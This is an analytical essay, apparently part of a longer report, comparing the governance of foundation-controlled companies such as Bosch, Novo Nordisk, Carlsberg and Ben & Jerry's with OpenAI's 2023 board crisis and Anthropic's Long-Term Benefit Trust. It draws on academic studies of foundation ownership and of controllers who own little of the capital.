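Bosch could raise outside equity without giving up control. Its Indian subsidiary, Bosch Limited, is already listed on the Mumbai stock exchange, and the German parent owns about 70% of it. Bosch could list other subsidiaries too. German law would also let it privately sell new non-voting shares in the parent. If these made up a tenth of the enlarged capital, the Bosch Foundation's stake would fall from 94% to about 85%, and the partnership would still cast 93% of the votes. A large investor would probably ask for a minimum dividend or a right to sell the shares back, which would give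 it some of the leverage that Anthropic's suppliers have.

Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own more than half of the brewing company's capital. The foundation then lowered the minimum to a quarter, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. In 2008 Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation now owns around 30% of the capital and has about three-quarters of the votes.

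Another German car parts maker, ZF Friedrichshafen, borrowed instead. A foundation administered by the city of Friedrichshafen owns most of it. ZF bought two American competitors, TRW in 2015 and Wabco in 2020, largely with debt and without changing its owners. Although its lenders had no votes, ZF had more than €10 billion of net debt to service when interest rates rose and car sales weakened, and it has since cut jobs and looked for buyers or partners for parts of the business.

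If Bosch's partners issued new shares, the foundation would have a right to buy enough of them to keep its percentage, unless the shareholders excluded that right. It would struggle to pay for them, because charity law obliges it to spend most of its income. It could not vote against issuing the shares, even though it owns most of the capital that would be diluted.

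## Whether such bodies use their power, and what research finds

Unlike the Bosch Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has kept its votes. It owns just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but can outvote all the other shareholders combined. In late 2025 it used that power to replace most of the company's board.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation and its company's board

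Each Novo Nordisk A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Through its investment company, Novo Holdings, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares, which make up about 24% of the capital, and B shares that make up another 4%. It therefore holds about 28% of the capital and about 77% of the votes.

The dispute was about business. Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, began to attend board meetings as an observer. According to Fortune (2025), he was expected to become a full director the following year.

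He became chair within months instead. The board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and otherwise stay the same, while the foundation wanted a much larger change, according to a board statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* reports that on 21 October Helge Lund, then the chair, said the two sides had failed to agree. The board called a special shareholders' meeting, partly because the foundation held a majority of the votes, so the directors had in effect conceded before anybody voted. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) published its list of candidates the same day.

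At the meeting on 14 November, Lund and six other directors stepped down and shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced.

| Directors of Novo Nordisk | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Elected by employees | 4 | 4 |
| Chief executive of Novo Holdings | 1 | 1 |
| Chair of the foundation | 0 | 1 |
| Others elected by shareholders | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

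The only shareholder-elected director who stayed was the head of the foundation's own investment company.

Some large investors disliked this. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, abstained, and the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the candidates, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had recommended abstaining. The foundation would have won by 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had voted no.

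The investors' concern about independence was reasonable, because Sørensen now chaired both the company and the foundation that controls it. Deccan Herald lists him as a non-independent director. He did give up a third post, the chair of Novo Holdings, which said he would lead Novo Nordisk's board only for a limited period.

The change was also somewhat improvised. One candidate, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew shortly before the vote. Novo Nordisk told its shareholders that the foundation would not replace him and would leave the new board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026. The new directors had no quick remedy for the company's troubles. In February 2026 Novo Nordisk forecast that its sales would fall by 5% to 13% that year, though most of the causes predated the new board.

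The case is good evidence that a body with no private owner can act decisively and in public. But the foundation owned 28% of the company, so it had lost a great deal of money, and it relies on Novo Nordisk for much of what it gives away. It could also see from the falling share price that something was wrong. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing if the share price fell, and they could not tell from a market price that a model was unsafe. A dangerous product might even raise the price for a while.

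### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had a simpler legal power than the Danish foundation. The board controlled the company through a non-profit with no shareholders, so it could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The staff's mass threat to leave was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

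No court or shareholder vote reversed Altman's removal. The directors could legally have kept him out, but they would have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

Accounts still differ on how far this was a test of OpenAI's safety mission. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission required it. On either account, a board with full legal authority could not get rid of a popular chief executive.

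The directors Anthropic's trust elects could dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three. They would then face employees who own stock and six other co-founders who control the general shareholder vote. To make the decision last, they would need a successor the researchers would work for and reasons they could publish on the first day. OpenAI's directors explained very little when they dismissed Altman, which made it easy for staff to side with him.

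### Two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give it a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors protected the company's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

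For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Opponents of the decision boycotted Unilever's products, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to permanently keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

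Fried and Reiter fairly describe this as "double trouble", because the directors harmed the investors and brought about the opposite of what they themselves wanted. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but share prices move for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the dispute caused. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

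The directors lost because they had power over the mission but not the operations, and Unilever used its control of operations to get around them. Anthropic's structure is less exposed to this because the trust's directors sit on the board that runs the whole business. There is no separate body in charge of operations that could quietly undo a decision they had won.

### What the trust is known to have done

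As far as the public can tell, the trust has mainly given advice, apart from appointing directors and its own new members. Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its impact on society. When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy.

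These descriptions show that Anthropic asks the trustees for their views, but they do not include a decision that turned out differently because of what a trustee said. Even an old example with the commercial details removed would help a lot.

Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report assesses the company's progress in five areas: the technical problems of AI safety, safety practices backed by law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and whether everyone shares in AI's benefits. Daniela Amodei writes in her foreword that the report sets out how Anthropic defines success. The company therefore chooses the goals and assesses its own progress, and the trustees comment at the end. They would have more influence if they chose some of the measures themselves before the year began.

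The foreword's examples are also easy for a business to support. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits, but they come from people using Anthropic's product, so shareholders would want them too. The trust exists for cases in which public benefit and revenue conflict.

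There is no well-known case of the trustees publicly disagreeing with Anthropic's managers. This could mean that they agree with the managers, that they argue in private as the directors of Ben & Jerry's long did, or that they seldom look closely, and an outsider could not tell which. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to publish so little.

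The stock-market listing makes such disputes slightly more visible. If a director of a listed American company resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, the company has to disclose this within four business days. A director elected by the trust who resigned in protest over a model release would leave a public record. The rule does not cover the trustees, because they are not directors. If a trustee resigned for the same reason, Anthropic could announce that the trustee's term had ended without mentioning the disagreement.

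### Why Bosch's partners leave fewer traces

Bosch's voting partnership is not known to have done anything like what the Danish foundation did. The closest possible case is Stefan Hartung's sudden resignation as chief executive in June 2026, but it is unclear whether the other partners pushed for it.

The partners rarely need to use their votes against anyone. Several of them sit on the supervisory board, so a partner who has lost confidence in a manager can tell him privately. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had only one of its own executives on a board of 12, plus an observer, and when persuasion failed it had to take the matter to a public meeting.

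Bosch's parent company is also unlisted, so Bosch can change the shareholders' half of its supervisory board without explaining why. Novo Nordisk, which is listed, had to announce its dispute to the stock market. The known interventions by such bodies therefore come mostly from listed companies and from relationships that have already broken down. A count of public disputes would make the Novo Nordisk Foundation look more active than Bosch's partners, who may get what they want before a dispute becomes public.

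### Studies of foundation-owned companies

A few famous disputes can't show how companies without private owners usually perform. Economists would expect such companies to perform badly, because foundation board members don't get richer when the company makes more money. Most of the systematic evidence comes from Denmark, which has many industrial foundations and good public records on them. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research.

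Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A figure often quoted from this line of research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. If the risk of disappearing were the same every year, these figures would correspond to annual losses of *d* in

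(1 − *d*)^40 = 0.60 and (1 − *d*)^40 = 0.10,

which gives 1.3% a year for the foundation-owned companies and 5.6% for the rest.

Some of the gap follows from the rules of ownership. A company that is taken over is no longer counted as a survivor, even if its owners make a large profit from the sale. Many foundations are not allowed to sell their companies, which rules out one of the most common ways for a successful business to lose its independence. Low borrowing probably accounts for more of the gap, since a company with little debt can get through several bad years.

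However, a company could survive for a century by being cautious without making much profit. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-controlled companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other companies listed there. *Performance and Policy of Foundation-Owned Firms in Germany* (Herrmann and Franke, 2002) reached a similar result for Germany. Block and colleagues (2020) studied 142 German foundation-owned firms and found that performance varied with the foundation's purpose, such as supporting a charity or a family, so an average across all such firms combines quite different owners.

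Employees seem to benefit as well. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid more and kept their staff longer. This could reflect generosity, or good management of a workforce that expects to stay.

### Managerial distance

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen studied 121 foundation-owned companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008 to try to explain why some do better than others. They combined several features of governance, including how few members the foundation's and company's boards shared, into a single measure of the distance between a foundation and its company's managers. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed much better.

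Their explanation is that a foundation board behaves like a "virtual owner" when its members don't also sit on the company's board. They have not built the factories or hired the managers, so they judge the company by its results, whereas people who sit on both boards are judging themselves.

The finding is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way. A foundation may leave a profitable company alone but send in its own people when the company performs poorly. This happened at Novo Nordisk, where poor performance led to Sørensen becoming chair of both the foundation and the company, which reduced the distance between them.

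On this measure, Bosch's partnership is close to the company, since its members include current and former managers, while Anthropic's trust is far from it. But greater distance may not make the trust's design better, because the foundations Hansmann and Thomsen studied owned shares and received dividends. Even a board member with no business experience could notice a sharp fall in the dividend and ask why. Anthropic's trustees receive no dividend and have no equivalent number for safety.

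### Controllers with little capital

Research on American companies is more pessimistic about people who control a business but own little of it. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University make the case in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019). They build on a model that Bebchuk had published in 2000 with Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis. In simplified form, suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit *b*, such as a well-paid job for a relative, and lowers the total value of the shares by *c*. A controller who owns a fraction *α* of the shares bears only *αc* of the loss and gains from the decision whenever

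*αc* < *b*, or *c* < *b*/*α*.

The smaller the stake, the more damage a selfish controller will accept for the same benefit.

| Part of the capital | Example | Largest loss worth causing for a private benefit of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | An ordinary majority owner | $2 million |
| 10% | Anthropic's co-founders together, now | $10 million |
| 2% | The co-founders once they have kept their pledges | $50 million |
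| 0.01% | Bosch's voting partnership | $10 billion |
| 0% | Anthropic's trustees | No limit |

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only about 9% of the capital to hold half the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the founding documents of American companies with several share classes. Most of the documents let the controller stay in control with a stake below 10%, and a sizeable minority allowed this with a stake below 5%.

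The foundation studies found nothing like the damage that the last rows of the table suggest, probably because *b* is usually small too. A founder who runs a company can give it contracts with his other businesses or make it buy him a jet. A member of a Danish foundation board gets a fee, which a regulator can cut if it is excessive. The trustees also get a fee, and they gain nothing from a sale or a product launch. With *α* and *b* both near zero, the inequality tells us little about how they will act, and the main worry is still a lack of effort.

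The inequality fits Anthropic's co-founders better because they both vote and manage. But even a 2% stake in the company would give them a great deal to lose.

Jay Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes do better after listing than those with one, which is evidence against Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning. Since 1980, they have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class companies trailed by 2.4 points, Lichtenberg reports. But a founder can insist on extra votes only if investors badly want the shares, so the companies with several classes probably included more of the best businesses to begin with.

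Three years is also a short time. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that companies with two share classes start with higher valuations than similar companies with one, but lose that advantage after roughly six to nine years. A founder's judgement may be worth more when the product is new than after the market has changed. Anthropic's co-founders can keep the Class F share for far longer than six to nine years.

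### Why results from old manufacturers may not carry over

Selection bias is also a problem for the foundation studies. Suppose 100 workshops open in the same year, 90 fail over the next 40 years, and the founders of the five best survivors leave their companies to foundations. A researcher who compares those five with the average new business will find that the five last much longer, even if the foundations do nothing. Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry removes some of this bias. It can't remove the bias that comes from what founders know about their companies, since founders who expect their company to collapse rarely leave it to a foundation.

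Anthropic's trust came before the company's success, so it avoids this bias, but that also makes Anthropic unlike the companies in the studies. A typical industrial foundation received a profitable business that paid for its own investment. Low borrowing and stable management suit such a company, but an AI developer that changed as slowly would soon lose its customers.

The speed of growth also matters for oversight. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that Mowshowitz describes as disappointing. At that rate, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year. If the trustees took a year to replace a director, the company would be very different by the time they chose someone. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had decades of experience with its company and a former chief executive as its chair, and it still acted only after the share price had collapsed.

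The most important limitation of these studies is that they measure profits, debts, wages and survival, but not whether a vote-holder prevented harm to outsiders. By these measures, a trust that delayed a dangerous model at great cost could look far worse than one that never objected to anything. The studies weaken the old argument that a company must decay without private owners, which is useful to know about Anthropic, but they provide almost no evidence on whether its trustees will make it safer.

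### What scholars expect of the trust

Legal scholars mostly expect trustees of this kind to do too little. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote after the OpenAI crisis that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". He attributed this to the need for large cash investments. In earlier work with Bebchuk, he argued that directors favour shareholders because shareholders appoint them and companies often tie directors' pay to the share price.

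The trust removes the first of these incentives for four of Anthropic's directors, but not the second if Anthropic pays them in stock, as listed American companies commonly do. A Class T director with several million dollars in shares would be less detached than the trustees who chose her. A week before the listing, Tallarita returned to the subject in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast about what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

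A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, which Fried and Reiter cite, adds employees to the list of pressures. It calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" and suggests that such companies may inevitably drift towards profit. The revolt by OpenAI's staff largely fits this account, but loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence could explain it just as well.

Fried and Reiter accept that trustees may do too little but think scholars have overlooked the danger of trustees doing too much. Nobody can write an incentive contract for "benefit humanity", so a trustee has only her own reading of the mission to guide her, and investors can't replace her if that reading is eccentric. They think Anthropic may have avoided a crisis so far because its investors have a "kill switch", the supermajority vote that can end the trust, but they argue that it also makes the trustees more timid.

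They wrote this in May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the terms of its listing. Ending the trust now takes 85% of the vote, so by their reasoning it is closer to Ben & Jerry's than they assumed. The trustees are freer to act on their mission, whether they do it well or badly.

Their comparison is limited because the directors of Ben & Jerry's could make a public announcement by themselves, while Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they elect. An eccentric trustee would have to persuade the other trustees and then find directors willing to carry out the plan. This makes a rash decision less likely, but it also slows down necessary ones.

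Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, interviewed two scholars who focus on what happens when the mission becomes expensive. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders obliged them to accept it, even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Public benefit status is meant to avoid that obligation. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come only when the public benefit costs money.

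Even a trust that passed that test might achieve little on its own. Fried and Reiter point out that if Anthropic held back a profitable model, competitors without such guardians would rush to take the business. They conclude that regulators should not count on companies to install such guardians voluntarily. This competition is a serious objection to relying on one company's trustees to protect the public, but a weaker objection to having the trust at all. A few months' delay at one leading developer could still matter if the others needed those months to catch up, or if it gave a government time to act.
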